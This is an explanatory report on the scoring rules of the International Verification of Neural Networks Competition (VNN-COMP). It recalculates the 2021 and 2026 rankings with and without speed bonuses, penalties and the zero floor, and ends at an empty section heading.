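# How VNN-COMP scores neural network verifiers, and whether its rankings depend on the formula

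## How a VNN-COMP score is built

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between programs that try to prove or refute stated properties of neural networks. Researchers have run it since 2020. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), they started it because such programs had become so numerous and specialised that practitioners struggled to choose between them. In 2026, thirteen programs competed on 3,373 tasks in the main track and were ranked by total score. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2344.0, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2278.6 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

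The total depends on how many points a program gets for a correct answer, how many it loses for a wrong one, whether speed counts, and how results from unequal sets of tasks are combined. The organisers have changed some of these choices over the years, and a different choice can change which program ranks first.

### One instance, three outcomes

The competing programs are called *verifiers*. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a typical set of tasks, called mnistfc, in which the networks read handwritten digits. The input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each a grey value between 0 and 1. The output is ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's reading. The verifier tries to prove that the reading stays correct however the pixels change, as long as none changes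 by more than 0.03. It has two minutes for the smallest network and five for the two larger ones.

An *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances that the organisers score together. The mnistfc benchmark had 90 instances, one for each combination of three networks, fifteen pictures and two sizes of shift (0.03 and 0.05).

Brix and colleagues write the general problem as ∀x: x ⊨ φ ⇒ N(x) ⊨ ψ. N is the network, φ is the condition on the input (here, every pixel is within 0.03 of the original) and ψ is the condition on the output (the correct digit scores highest). The output condition must hold for every permitted picture, and these pictures fill a continuous box in 784 dimensions, so testing them one at a time would never finish.

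SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen entered in 2026, shows how a program can still decide whether the property holds. It begins with an attack, changing the pixels step by step in the direction that most favours a wrong digit while staying inside the permitted range. If the network then scores a wrong digit highest, the verifier has found a *counterexample*, an input that violates the property, and it stops.

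If the attack fails, SuperSimple calculates bounds, layer by layer, that are certain to contain every value the network can produce on the permitted pictures. If the bounds show that the correct digit beats each of the nine others by at least 0.4, no permitted picture can change the reading, and SuperSimple reports a *proof*. But the bounds are usually wider than the true range. If they only show that the correct digit trails by no more than 0.2, the property may hold or fail, and SuperSimple gives no answer. At this point, stronger verifiers split the problem into smaller pieces and calculate tighter bounds for each, until they settle every piece or run out of time.

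On the 90 mnistfc instances of 2021, α,β-CROWN produced 49 proofs and 21 counterexamples, and scored zero on the other 20. In the competition's files, a proof is labeled "unsat" and a counterexample "sat", because each file describes the conditions a counterexample would have to satisfy. "Unsat", short for unsatisfiable, means that no such input exists.

### Checking an answer without an answer key

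For most instances, nobody knows the true answer beforehand. The instances come from trained networks, and finding the answers in advance would take a better verifier than any in the contest. Some instances remain unsolved afterwards. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists a question mark instead of a result for nearly half of the 72 instances in an image-segmentation benchmark, because no verifier settled them.

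The organisers can check a counterexample without knowing the correct answer in advance. It is a list of input numbers, so they can confirm that the numbers lie in the permitted range, run the network on them and compare the output with the property. They discard the output that the verifier supplies and use the one from their own run, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

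A proof in VNN-COMP is only the answer "unsat". The verifier submits no reasoning that others could check, and testing individual inputs, however many, cannot confirm a claim about all of them. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. For now, the organisers place the burden of proof on whichever verifier claims a violation. A proof counts as correct unless a verifier submits a valid counterexample to the same property, which shows that the proof is wrong.

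SobolBox, a verifier by Sarthak Das, earned full points under that rule in 2026 for unsound answers that no rival refuted. It samples many inputs, searches near the promising ones for the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if the extremes it found do not violate the property. The true extremes may lie elsewhere, so Das calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox and eight other verifiers got full marks on linearizenn_2024, a benchmark of 60 instances, with 59 proofs and one counterexample each.

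Two benchmarks in the 2026 edition address this weakness. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino translated 100 logic formulas into networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the right answer is known for each. SoundnessBench contains instances with planted counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. The organisers had not yet based scoring on the known answers, even for these benchmarks, but they mention it as something to explore.

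### From points to a total

A verifier's *points* on a benchmark are the sum of its rewards and penalties there. Since 2021 a correct answer has normally earned 10 points and a wrong one has cost 100 or more, while no answer has counted as 0. Some editions added a small bonus for speed. The published results then follow this formula:

benchmark score = 100 × max(0, points) / (highest points of any verifier on that benchmark)

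The expression max(0, points) equals the points if they are positive and 0 otherwise. The total is the sum of the benchmark scores. The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

Dividing by the best result gives every benchmark the same weight, as the organisers intend. In 2026 the benchmark cersyve had 12 instances and safenlp_2024 had 1,080, and the best verifiers solved all of them. One correct answer on cersyve therefore added 8.3 points to a verifier's benchmark score, 90 times as much as one on safenlp_2024. In 2022 FastBATLLNN, which handles only one special kind of network, solved 32 instances, came top on the one benchmark it could enter and finished with a total of 100.0. AveriNN also entered one benchmark and solved 100 instances, but the best verifier there solved 296, and AveriNN's total was 29.1.

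Because every benchmark carries equal weight, the ranking favours verifiers that support all of them. Brix and colleagues acknowledge this bias and defend it as an incentive to build methods that carry over to new problems, but they also worry that it deters new teams.

The same division makes each verifier's score depend on its best rival. On vit_2023, a benchmark of 200 instances built on small image-recognition transformers, α,β-CROWN had 123 proofs in 2026 and a benchmark score of 61.5, because another verifier, ACT, had 200 proofs. Without ACT, the same 123 proofs would have scored 100. Nobody submitted a counterexample to any of the 200 properties, so all of ACT's proofs counted. An unchecked proof can therefore lower the other verifiers' scores. The lack of counterexamples is only weak evidence that ACT's proofs are correct, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all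 instances with findable counterexamples. They warn that this version may not expose unsound verifiers.

Nor does a score of 100 mean a solved benchmark. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on challenging_certified_training_2026 with 38 of 60 instances.

### The zero floor

The max(0, …) in the formula is the *zero floor*, which gives a verifier with negative points on a benchmark a score of 0 for that benchmark. The floor appears in the result tables, but the rules sections of the 2021 and 2026 reports describe only the division by the best verifier's points. In the tables of Bak and colleagues, the verifier Marabou has −2,260 points on one benchmark and a score of 0%. In those of Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox has −110 points on cgan2026 and a score of 0. Without the floor, SobolBox would have scored −55.0, since the best verifiers had 200 points.

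There is a good case for the floor. Agate, a newcomer in 2026, had a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, and the organisers judged 661 of its answers on safenlp_2024 wrong, which brought its points there to −97,530. Without the floor, that benchmark would have lowered its total score by 903 points, more than it could have won back on nine others. The drawback is that once a verifier is below zero on a benchmark, further wrong answers there don't lower its total score.

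Because of the floor and the equal weighting, a wrong answer also lowers a verifier's score more on some benchmarks than on others. In 2026, the verifier nnenum gave 183 correct answers and one wrong one on acasxu_2023, and three correct answers and one wrong one on cersyve. Each wrong answer carried a 150-point penalty, which lowered nnenum's benchmark score from 98.4 to 90.3 on acasxu_2023 and from 25.0 to 0 on cersyve.

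### A worked example and three recalculations

In an invented example, three verifiers, A, B and C, compete on two benchmarks, Digits with 20 instances and Signs with 5. The example uses the point values from VNN-COMP 2022. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 100. On each instance, the fastest verifier with a correct answer gets 2 extra points and the next fastest gets 1.

On Digits, B solves all 20 instances and is always the fastest, so it earns 20 × 12 = 240 points. A solves 12 instances and is always second fastest, so it earns 12 × 11 = 132. C solves nine of those 12 and is always slower than both A and B, so it earns 9 × 10 = 90.

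On Signs, B answers all five instances first and gets four right. On the last one, B reports a proof but A submits a valid counterexample, so B loses 100 points and ends with 4 × 12 − 100 = −52. A solves all five instances. It is second to B on four and the fastest correct verifier on the last, so it earns 4 × 11 + 12 = 56. C solves three of the instances that B got right and earns 3 × 10 = 30.

| Verifier | Points, Digits | Points, Signs | Score, Digits | Score, Signs | Total |
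|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 132 | 56 | 55.0 | 100.0 | 155.0 |
| B | 240 | −52 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| C | 90 | 30 | 37.5 | 53.6 | 91.1 |

A wins with 17 correct answers to B's 24 because B's one mistake erased its score on a whole benchmark. C's total depends on which other verifiers compete. If B had not entered, C would have received the second-place bonuses and been scored against a weaker leader on Digits, which would have raised its total to about 124 with the same answers.

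Three recalculations test how much such a ranking depends on particular rules. Each changes one rule, keeps the others, and recomputes the highest points total on every benchmark, because a different verifier may now lead.

- *No speed bonus*: a correct answer earns the same points however fast it came.
- *No penalty*: an answer that the organisers judged wrong earns 0, like no answer at all.
- *No zero floor*: negative points become a negative benchmark score, which counts against the total.

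| Rules | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | 155.0 | 100.0 | 91.1 | A, B, C |
| No speed bonus | 160.0 | 100.0 | 105.0 | A, C, B |
| No penalty | 155.0 | 185.7 | 91.1 | B, A, C |
| No zero floor | 155.0 | 7.1 | 91.1 | A, C, B |

Every recalculation changes the order in this invented example, though it might not with real results. Removing the speed bonus leaves B's total at 100.0, but B drops to last place because its lead on Digits shrinks and C's score there rises from 37.5 to 45.0. Removing the penalty changes B's points on Signs from −52 to 48 and makes B the winner. Removing the floor lowers B's score on Signs to −92.9, which nearly cancels its perfect score on Digits.

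The same steps can be applied to a published row. On cgan2026, SobolBox had 19 correct answers and two wrong ones, each with a 150-point penalty, for a total of −110 points. The 2026 edition gave no speed bonus, so the first recalculation changes nothing. Without the penalty, the total becomes 190 points and the benchmark score becomes 95.0. If the penalty stays but the zero floor is removed, the benchmark score is −55.0.

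The recalculated figures in this and later sections are this report's own arithmetic on the organisers' published tables, not official results. They assume that the verifiers would have given the same answers under a different formula. This assumption matters most if the penalty for wrong answers is removed, because a team could then program its verifier to report a proof whenever it failed to find a counterexample.

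## 2020 and 2021: the first points, speed bonuses and the subtraction of start-up time

The first edition, in 2020, had no ranking. In *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation*, Johnson (2020) called the competition "friendly" and said it would not rank tools because the field was so young. The aims were to share benchmarks, move towards common file formats and learn which methods worked on which problems. Johnson and the co-chair, Changliu Liu, said they might give one award for the best results if they found a sponsor.

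The 2020 results would have been a poor basis for a ranking. Each team ran its verifier on its own computers, which Brix and colleagues report had from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 GB of memory. Only one of the eight teams entered all five benchmarks. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) reports that teams submitted results for six verifiers on ACAS Xu, the best-known benchmark. ACAS Xu consists of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One of its properties is that the network must advise a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first posed these problems in 2017, some runs took days and others never finished.

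Participants still compared themselves with one another. SAIL (2020), the Imperial College London group behind the verifiers Venus and VeriNet, wrote that the competition had not ranked the toolkits, but described both of its own as "among the top-performing in several benchmarks".

In 2021 the organisers introduced points, prizes and a ranking, and ran all 12 verifiers themselves on rented machines. Each team chose between two machines, each costing roughly three dollars an hour. One had 48 processors and 384 GB of memory. The other had 8 processors and 61 GB of memory, but also a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once.

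### What an answer earned

Bak and colleagues give these point values for a single instance in 2021:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 |
| Correct counterexample, hard to find | 10 |
| Correct counterexample, easy to find | 1 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −100 |
| Speed bonus, fastest verifier | +2 |
| Speed bonus, second-fastest verifier | +1 |

The organisers found most wrong answers by comparing the verifiers' results, because a verifier that reported a violation did not yet have to submit the violating input.

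A counterexample counted as easy if random tests or a simple attack had already found one. Randgen, a random-testing program listed in the result tables as a thirteenth entrant, found 28 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, where the best verifiers found 47. A verifier that found those 28 therefore got 28 points for them instead of 280.

This rule decided the order of two tools near the bottom of the ranking. DNNF, from the University of Virginia, searches for counterexamples and never attempts a proof. It found 41 on ACAS Xu, including all 28 easy ones, and finished with 24.3 points, just behind the verifier RPM with 25.4. If every correct counterexample had earned 10 points, DNNF would have finished ahead of RPM, with 38.2 points to 34.1, and the rest of the ranking would have stayed the same.

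The published points fit a narrower definition of "easy" than the written rule. They add up if counterexamples that randgen found earned 1 point and all others earned 10, however quickly an attack found them. On marabou-cifar10, an image-recognition benchmark, the verifier ERAN found 52 counterexamples and earned full points for the 51 on which it was fastest or tied for fastest. But DNNF, which also relies on an attack, found only two counterexamples there, so whether a "simple" attack would have succeeded depends on the attack.

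### What speed earned

A 2-point speed bonus can matter even though a correct answer earns 10 points. A benchmark score is a percentage of the leader's points, so the leader's bonuses lower every other tool's score. On verivital, a benchmark of handwritten-digit networks, α,β-CROWN solved 60 instances and VeriNet solved 58, or 96.7% as many. α,β-CROWN also earned 104 points in speed bonuses while VeriNet earned none, which reduced VeriNet's benchmark score to 82.4.

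Two rules kept tiny differences in time from deciding who got a bonus. The organisers counted any time under 1.0 second as 1.0 second, and they treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. A time of 0.3 seconds therefore tied with 1.1 seconds, because it counted as 1.0, but it still beat 1.3 seconds.

All the verifiers that tied for first place on an instance received the full 2 points, and ties were common. The tables record 759 first-place finishes on the 186 ACAS Xu instances. Easy instances seem to have carried no speed bonus, since on another benchmark, nn4sys, α,β-CROWN solved 75 instances, two of them easy, and the tables list it as fastest on 73. If the 28 easy ACAS Xu instances also carried no bonus, an average of nearly five verifiers shared first place on each of the other 158.

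On instances like these, a verifier gained little by being the very fastest, but lost 2 points if it took a second or two longer than the rest. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, nnenum, VeriNet, oval and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 of the 186 instances. Of these, nnenum was fastest or joint fastest on 155 and won the benchmark with 1,910 points. α,β-CROWN was fastest or joint fastest on only 67 and came sixth with a benchmark score of 90.7, behind two verifiers that had solved fewer instances.

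The speed bonus depended partly on the choice of machine. nnenum ran on the machine with 48 processors and α,β-CROWN on the one with a GPU. The two machines cost the same to rent, which made the comparison reasonable, but each suited some methods and benchmarks better than others. Several teams told the organisers that their verifiers would have been faster with both a strong processor and a GPU, which neither machine had.

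### Subtracting start-up time

Before a verifier starts on an instance, it has to load its software libraries and perhaps reserve the GPU. Bak and colleagues mention that this can take about five seconds, while some ACAS Xu instances take less than one second to verify. If the organisers had used raw times, the speed bonuses on such instances would mostly have gone to whichever program loaded fastest.

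They therefore subtracted each verifier's *start-up overhead* from all its times. To measure it, they added trivial networks that take almost no work to verify to the test runs, and took each verifier's shortest time on any instance as its overhead. Marabou's overhead was 0.2 seconds, nnenum's 1.0, oval's 5.1 and α,β-CROWN's 6.1. RPM's was 52.2 seconds, nearly half the ACAS Xu time limit of 116 seconds.

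The organisers' log for one ACAS Xu instance (network 4-2, property 2) shows the whole calculation. nnenum finished after 7.37 seconds. Subtracting its overhead of 1.0 leaves 6.37, which the log rounds to 6.4. Five verifiers proved the property:

| Verifier | Corrected time (seconds) | Points |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 6.4 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| venus2 | 10.5 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| VeriNet | 41.1 | 10 |
| oval | 62.5 | 10 |
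| α,β-CROWN | 64.8 | 10 |

No two of these times are within 0.2 seconds of each other, so no two verifiers share a bonus. Six other verifiers, including ERAN and Marabou, ran out of time and got no points.

Subtracting the overheads does not affect the points on this instance. With them added back, nnenum still leads at 7.4 seconds and venus2 is still second at 12.2. The subtraction does affect the points on an instance that takes half a second of real work. α,β-CROWN would finish after 6.6 seconds and nnenum after 1.5, but once the organisers had subtracted the overheads, both times would count as 1.0 second and both verifiers would get 2 points.

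The method works if a verifier needs about the same time to start on every run. ERAN did not.

### ERAN, oval and the shared third place

ERAN came from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, and oval from the University of Oxford. Both teams chose the GPU machine, but ERAN ran only on CPUs for two benchmarks, ACAS Xu and eran, which its own team had proposed. ERAN took 7.1 seconds to start with the GPU and 3.7 seconds without it.

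The organisers at first used one overhead figure per verifier. They took the shortest time, so ERAN's figure came from its runs without the GPU, and the correction failed to remove about 3.4 seconds of start-up time from every GPU run. A GPU run with half a second of real work lasted 7.6 seconds in all and had a corrected time of 3.9 seconds instead of 0.5. A rival with the same half second of work was given a time of 1.0 seconds and received the speed bonus.

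The notes that VNN-COMP published with its 2021 result files trace the problem to an improvement. ERAN's team had shortened the start-up on benchmarks that did not need the GPU, and this lowered the overhead figure for all the others. If ERAN had been equally slow to start in both modes, the single figure would have been right. After presenting the results in July 2021, and after hearing from the teams, the organisers added a second calculation with a separate overhead for each of ERAN's modes. They published both totals:

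| Verifier | One overhead per verifier | One overhead per mode |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.2 | 779.7 |
| VeriNet | 701.2 | 705.0 |
| ERAN | 581.1 | 643.4 |
| oval | 582.0 | 581.8 |

Oval came third by 0.9 points when the organisers subtracted a single overhead, but ERAN came third by 61.6 points when they subtracted a separate overhead for each mode, so they awarded two third places. Bak and colleagues explain that the order depended on the choice of overhead and, with the single overhead, also on how they judged wrong answers.

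A change of a few seconds could move ERAN's total by 62.3 points because so many verifiers tied at the one-second minimum. With the correct overhead, ERAN was fastest or joint fastest on 36 of the 43 instances it solved on cifar10_resnet, 51 of 52 on marabou-cifar10, 47 of 56 on mnistfc and 56 of 58 on verivital. An extra 3.4 seconds would have removed nearly all of its speed bonuses on these instances. The single overhead in effect cancelled ERAN's speed bonuses on the six scored benchmarks where it used the GPU. Those bonuses were worth 60 or 61 points, nearly the whole difference between the two calculations.

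The calculation with one overhead per mode is the better measurement because it subtracts the start-up time that ERAN actually had. By that measure ERAN came third, and the near-tie with oval was a measurement error. The argument for oval is procedural, since the organisers changed the method after presenting the results, and the change helped one verifier. Awarding two third places was a fair resolution, although the two published totals are not equally good evidence of which verifier did better.

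The organisers must have changed something besides the overhead after the presentation, perhaps their verdict on a disputed answer or one of the result files. SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award and is category winner* (2021) reports that VeriNet had won the mnistfc benchmark, and the award certificate that VNN-COMP (2021) issued to α,β-CROWN's team on 19 July does not include mnistfc among the team's five benchmark wins. Yet in the final tables α,β-CROWN leads mnistfc with 772 points to VeriNet's 716. ERAN's overhead cannot explain this reversal, because VeriNet had 60 correct answers there and could not have exceeded 720 points even with every possible speed bonus, while slower times for ERAN could only have helped α,β-CROWN.

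### 2021 without the speed bonus

Without a speed bonus, overhead affects the score only if it determines whether an answer arrives within the time limit. The published tables do not list points without the bonus, but these can be worked out from the figures given for each verifier on each benchmark, which are its numbers of proofs and counterexamples, its points and how often it was fastest. The tables omit the number of second places.

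For nnenum on ACAS Xu, the calculation starts from 138 proofs and 47 counterexamples. randgen found 28 counterexamples, so 28 of nnenum's 47 were easy and 19 were hard:

138 × 10 + 19 × 10 + 28 × 1 = 1,598 points

The published figure is 1,910, which leaves 312 points for speed. nnenum was fastest 155 times, which earned it 310 points, and the other 2 must come from two second places. The same check works for the other verifiers. For example, Marabou found 46 counterexamples and missed one, which must have been hard. If it had been easy, only 222 points would be left for speed, but Marabou's 115 first places alone were worth 230.

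| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Published points | Points without bonus | Published score | Score without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 138 | 47 | 1,910 | 1,598 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VeriNet | 138 | 47 | 1,852 | 1,598 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Marabou | 137 | 46 | 1,809 | 1,578 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| oval | 138 | 47 | 1,794 | 1,598 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| venus2 | 138 | 46 | 1,778 | 1,588 | 93.1 | 99.4 |
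| α,β-CROWN | 138 | 47 | 1,732 | 1,598 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| ERAN | 125 | 46 | 1,506 | 1,458 | 78.8 | 91.2 |
| Debona | 84 | 42 | 1,086 | 1,008 | 56.9 | 63.1 |

Without the bonus, four verifiers share first place on ACAS Xu, and α,β-CROWN rises from sixth place to joint first.

The totals below come from applying the same steps to all eight scored benchmarks. They leave out a ninth, cifar2020, which reused two networks from the 2020 edition and did not count towards the ranking. Penalties stay as they were, and a negative benchmark score still counts as zero. As a check on the method, the number of 100-point penalties that the calculation requires for each verifier matches the organisers' count of wrong answers.

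On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks that look up positions in a database, randgen found two easy counterexamples. It is unclear from the tables how many of these some of the verifiers found, so the totals for those verifiers are ranges.

| Verifier | Published total (one overhead per mode) | Total without speed bonus |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.7 | 800.0 |
| VeriNet | 705.0 | 730.9 to 733.4 |
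| ERAN | 643.4 | 668.9 to 670.1 |
| oval | 581.8 | 593.5 |
| Marabou | 339.0 | 371.1 |
| Debona | 201.9 | 194.9 |
| venus2 | 189.2 | 199.4 to 200.7 |
| nnenum | 184.6 | 188.6 |
| nnv | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| NV.jl | 48.1 | 56.3 to 57.5 |
| RPM | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| DNNF | 24.3 | 26.7 |

α,β-CROWN reaches 800, the highest total possible with eight benchmarks. It led or shared the lead on every one of them in points for answers, and lost its 20.3 points in the published ranking entirely to faster rivals on ACAS Xu and oval21. Its first place does not depend on the speed bonus, and neither does VeriNet's second.

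Without the speed bonuses, the only change in the ranking is that venus2 passes Debona for sixth, whichever end of its range is correct. Debona was quick on the instances it could solve. On the eran benchmark it earned 290 points for its answers, after two penalties, and another 85 for speed. Without the bonus, its score there falls from 56.0 to 47.5. venus2 gains on ACAS Xu and nn4sys, where the leaders had earned far larger bonuses.

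ERAN now leads oval by at least 75 points, so the dispute about overhead no longer affects their order. Nearly all of the gap comes from cifar10_resnet, a benchmark built on residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. α,β-CROWN's team had proposed it to encourage verifiers that handle more than simple layered networks. ERAN scored 74.1 there without the bonus, and oval scored nothing because it did not enter. The two are nearly tied on the other seven benchmarks, where ERAN has between 594.7 and 595.9 points and oval has 593.5.

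Third place thus depended more on the choice of benchmarks than on the speed bonus, at least once the organisers had measured the overhead correctly. Under the published rules with one overhead per mode, also counting cifar2020 would have narrowed ERAN's lead over oval from 61.6 to 40.8 points, because oval won that benchmark. Leaving out cifar10_resnet under the same rules would have put oval ahead, 581.8 to 562.8.

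## 2021: wrong answers judged by majority, and negative scores counted as zero

In 2021, verifiers did not yet have to submit their counterexamples, so when one verifier reported that a property holds and another that it is violated, the organisers had no input to check. Instead, they used the verifiers' answers to decide which result was correct. Bak and colleagues describe two ways of doing this.

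### Voting and odd-one-out

Under *voting*, the answer that most verifiers gave counts as correct, and every verifier that gave the other answer gets the 100-point penalty. If the vote is tied, the organisers don't score the instance.

Under *odd-one-out*, a verifier gets the penalty only if it alone disagrees with two or more others. The organisers ignore the instance if at least two verifiers gave each answer, or if only two verifiers answered and they disagree.

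In this invented example, five verifiers answer four instances:

| Instance | A | B | C | D | E | Voting | Odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds | holds | holds | holds | violated | E wrong | E wrong |
| 2 | holds | holds | holds | violated | violated | D and E wrong | ignored |
| 3 | holds | holds | violated | violated | no answer | ignored | ignored |
| 4 | holds | violated | no answer | no answer | no answer | ignored | ignored |

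The rules differ only if the smaller side has at least two verifiers and the larger side has more, as on instance 2. Leaving speed bonuses aside, voting gives A, B and C 10 points each on that instance and takes 100 each from D and E, while odd-one-out gives all five zero. Odd-one-out penalizes verifiers in fewer cases, but two verifiers with the same bug can both avoid a penalty.

The scoring script that VNN-COMP published with the 2021 results lets anyone choose how to handle disagreements between verifiers. Its resolve_conflicts setting can be "voting", "odd_one_out" or "ignore", which drops every instance on which verifiers disagree. The accompanying notes show the script set to "voting", and Brix and colleagues later described the 2021 rule as a majority vote. But Bak and colleagues used "odd_one_out" for their benchmark tables, and the scores in those tables add up to the published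 totals with one overhead per mode. The recalculations below therefore start from "odd_one_out".

According to Bak and colleagues, the choice generally had only a slight effect on the scores. It mattered for third place because ERAN and oval were only 0.9 points apart with a single overhead per verifier. A 10-point answer adds 0.5 points to a verifier's score on the ACAS Xu benchmark and 6.1 on oval21, so counting or ignoring one or two instances could reverse the order of ERAN and oval.

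### When the majority is wrong

Both rules can penalize the only correct verifier. Suppose E finds a real counterexample on instance 1, and A, B, C and D all miss it because of the same rounding error. E loses 100 points, and the other four get 10 points each for a false proof. Voting is a poor method here because one valid counterexample refutes any number of proofs. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier in the minority may have been correct.

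The votes in 2021 were not independent, either. Debona began as a modified copy of VeriNet. Oval computed some bounds with Beta-CROWN, a method the α,β-CROWN team had developed. Five of the twelve verifiers relied on the same commercial solver, Gurobi. An error in a shared component could therefore produce several votes for the same wrong answer.

Later work found errors of this kind in leading verifiers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier tested. Ordinary benchmark networks are not designed to mislead verifiers, and neither paper re-examines the disagreements of 2021, so there is no evidence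 that a majority was wrong that year. But the top four verifiers' clean record in 2021 depends partly on their agreement with one another.

### Where the wrong answers fell

Bak and colleagues count 58 wrong answers from five verifiers. α,β-CROWN, VeriNet, ERAN and oval had none. The organisers' table gives only each verifier's total, but the points on each benchmark show where the penalties fell:

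| Verifier | Wrong answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 26 | verivital 26 |
| Debona | 14 | nn4sys 12, eran 2 |
| nnv | 12 | verivital 7, oval21 2, cifar2020 2, mnistfc 1 |
| NV.jl | 5 | ACAS Xu 5 |
| venus2 | 1 | nn4sys 1 |

Without the two on the unscored cifar2020, 56 wrong answers remain on the scored benchmarks.

The verivital benchmark had 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN solved them all, with 53 proofs and 7 counterexamples. Marabou also answered all 60. It got 27 proofs and the same 7 violations right, so its 26 wrong answers must have been reports of violations where α,β-CROWN had a proof. nnv had 53 correct proofs and 7 wrong answers, so it must have reported that the property holds on every instance, including the 7 with counterexamples.

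Voting and odd-one-out give the same verdicts here. On each of the 26 instances, Marabou alone disagreed with at least two verifiers that reported a proof. On the other 7, nnv alone disagreed with five verifiers that reported a violation. If a second verifier had made the same 7 mistakes as nnv, odd-one-out would have ignored those instances and penalised neither verifier, whereas voting would have penalised both.

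The script's "ignore" setting would have helped Marabou far more. It would have removed all 33 disputed instances, so Marabou's wrong answers would have eliminated instances that its rivals had solved. Marabou had the remaining 27 right, which would have given it 270 points. No tool could have earned more than 27 × 12 = 324, so Marabou's benchmark score would have been at least 83 instead of 0.

Leaving out disputed problems makes more sense when organisers are choosing tasks before a contest. *Some further questions on benchmarks status*, a mailing-list message from SMT-COMP, a competition between solvers for logical formulas, describes such a rule. The organisers ran the previous year's solvers on problems with unknown answers, and accepted an answer only if at least two solvers agreed and none disagreed. Wrong answers given during the new contest therefore could not remove a problem.

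The count of 58 also leaves out RPM's faulty results on mnistfc. After the competition, the organisers found that RPM had misread the property files for that benchmark, and they removed its results there. This may explain why VeriNet won mnistfc at the July presentation but α,β-CROWN leads it in the final tables. α,β-CROWN solved ten more mnistfc instances than VeriNet. If RPM had contradicted α,β-CROWN on instances that no other verifier solved, those instances would not have counted under either rule, and removing RPM's results would have restored α,β-CROWN's points.

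### 2021 without the penalty and without the zero floor

On verivital, Marabou's 34 correct answers earned 340 points and its 26 wrong ones cost 2,600:

34 × 10 − 26 × 100 = −2,260 points

The best verifier on this benchmark had 704 points, so Marabou's score would have been −321.0 without the zero floor. With the floor it was 0, so Marabou's total of 339.0 came entirely from its six other benchmarks. Without the floor, its total would have been 339.0 − 321.0 = 18.0.

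Three other verifiers had negative points on scored benchmarks. Debona had −722 on nn4sys, NV.jl had −23 on ACAS Xu, and nnv had −31 on oval21 and −168 on verivital. The table below shows every total recalculated, first with wrong answers earning 0 instead of −100, and then with the −100 penalty but without counting negative benchmark scores as zero. Speed bonuses are unchanged. The numbers in brackets are places.

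| Verifier | Published total | No penalty | No zero floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.7 (1) | 777.1 (1) | 779.7 (1) |
| VeriNet | 705.0 (2) | 702.4 (2) | 705.0 (2) |
| ERAN | 643.4 (3) | 641.9 (3) | 643.4 (3) |
| oval | 581.8 (4) | 578.8 (4) | 581.8 (4) |
| Marabou | 339.0 (5) | 386.2 (5) | 18.0 (11) |
| Debona | 201.9 (6) | 286.2 (6) | 119.7 (7) |
| venus2 | 189.2 (7) | 200.6 (8) | 189.2 (5) |
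| nnenum | 184.6 (8) | 184.1 (9) | 184.6 (6) |
| nnv | 57.2 (9) | 245.8 (7) | 14.5 (12) |
| NV.jl | 48.1 (10) | 73.0 (10) | 46.9 (8) |
| RPM | 25.4 (11) | 25.4 (11) | 25.4 (9) |
| DNNF | 24.3 (12) | 24.3 (12) | 24.3 (10) |

The top four tools keep their places in both recalculations. Without the penalty, they lose up to three points because nnv then wins oval21, which slightly lowers every other tool's score on that benchmark. With 16 proofs and 9 points in speed bonuses, nnv scores 169 there to oval's 164.

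nnv gains the most from removing the penalty. Its total more than quadruples and it moves up from ninth place to seventh, ahead of venus2 and nnenum. Most of the gain comes from oval21 and from verivital, where it would score 75.6 for reporting that every property holds. That is a strong argument for having a penalty.

Marabou's fifth place depends on the floor. With the floor in place, the penalty for wrong answers hardly affects its rank. Without the floor, Marabou drops to eleventh, behind RPM, which entered only one benchmark, and DNNF, which never attempts a proof. Marabou solved 364 instances across all its benchmarks, against 72 for RPM and 55 for DNNF. It would have kept fifth place without the floor if the penalty had been no more than 49 points per wrong answer.

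Eleventh place would be harsh for a verifier whose wrong answers were all on one benchmark. But the floor gives Marabou the same total as if it had skipped verivital, so a reader who sees only the ranking cannot tell that it gave 26 wrong answers. Bak and colleagues did publish the error counts in a separate table, and they suggested a follow-up study of the causes.

### Wrong answers that cost nothing

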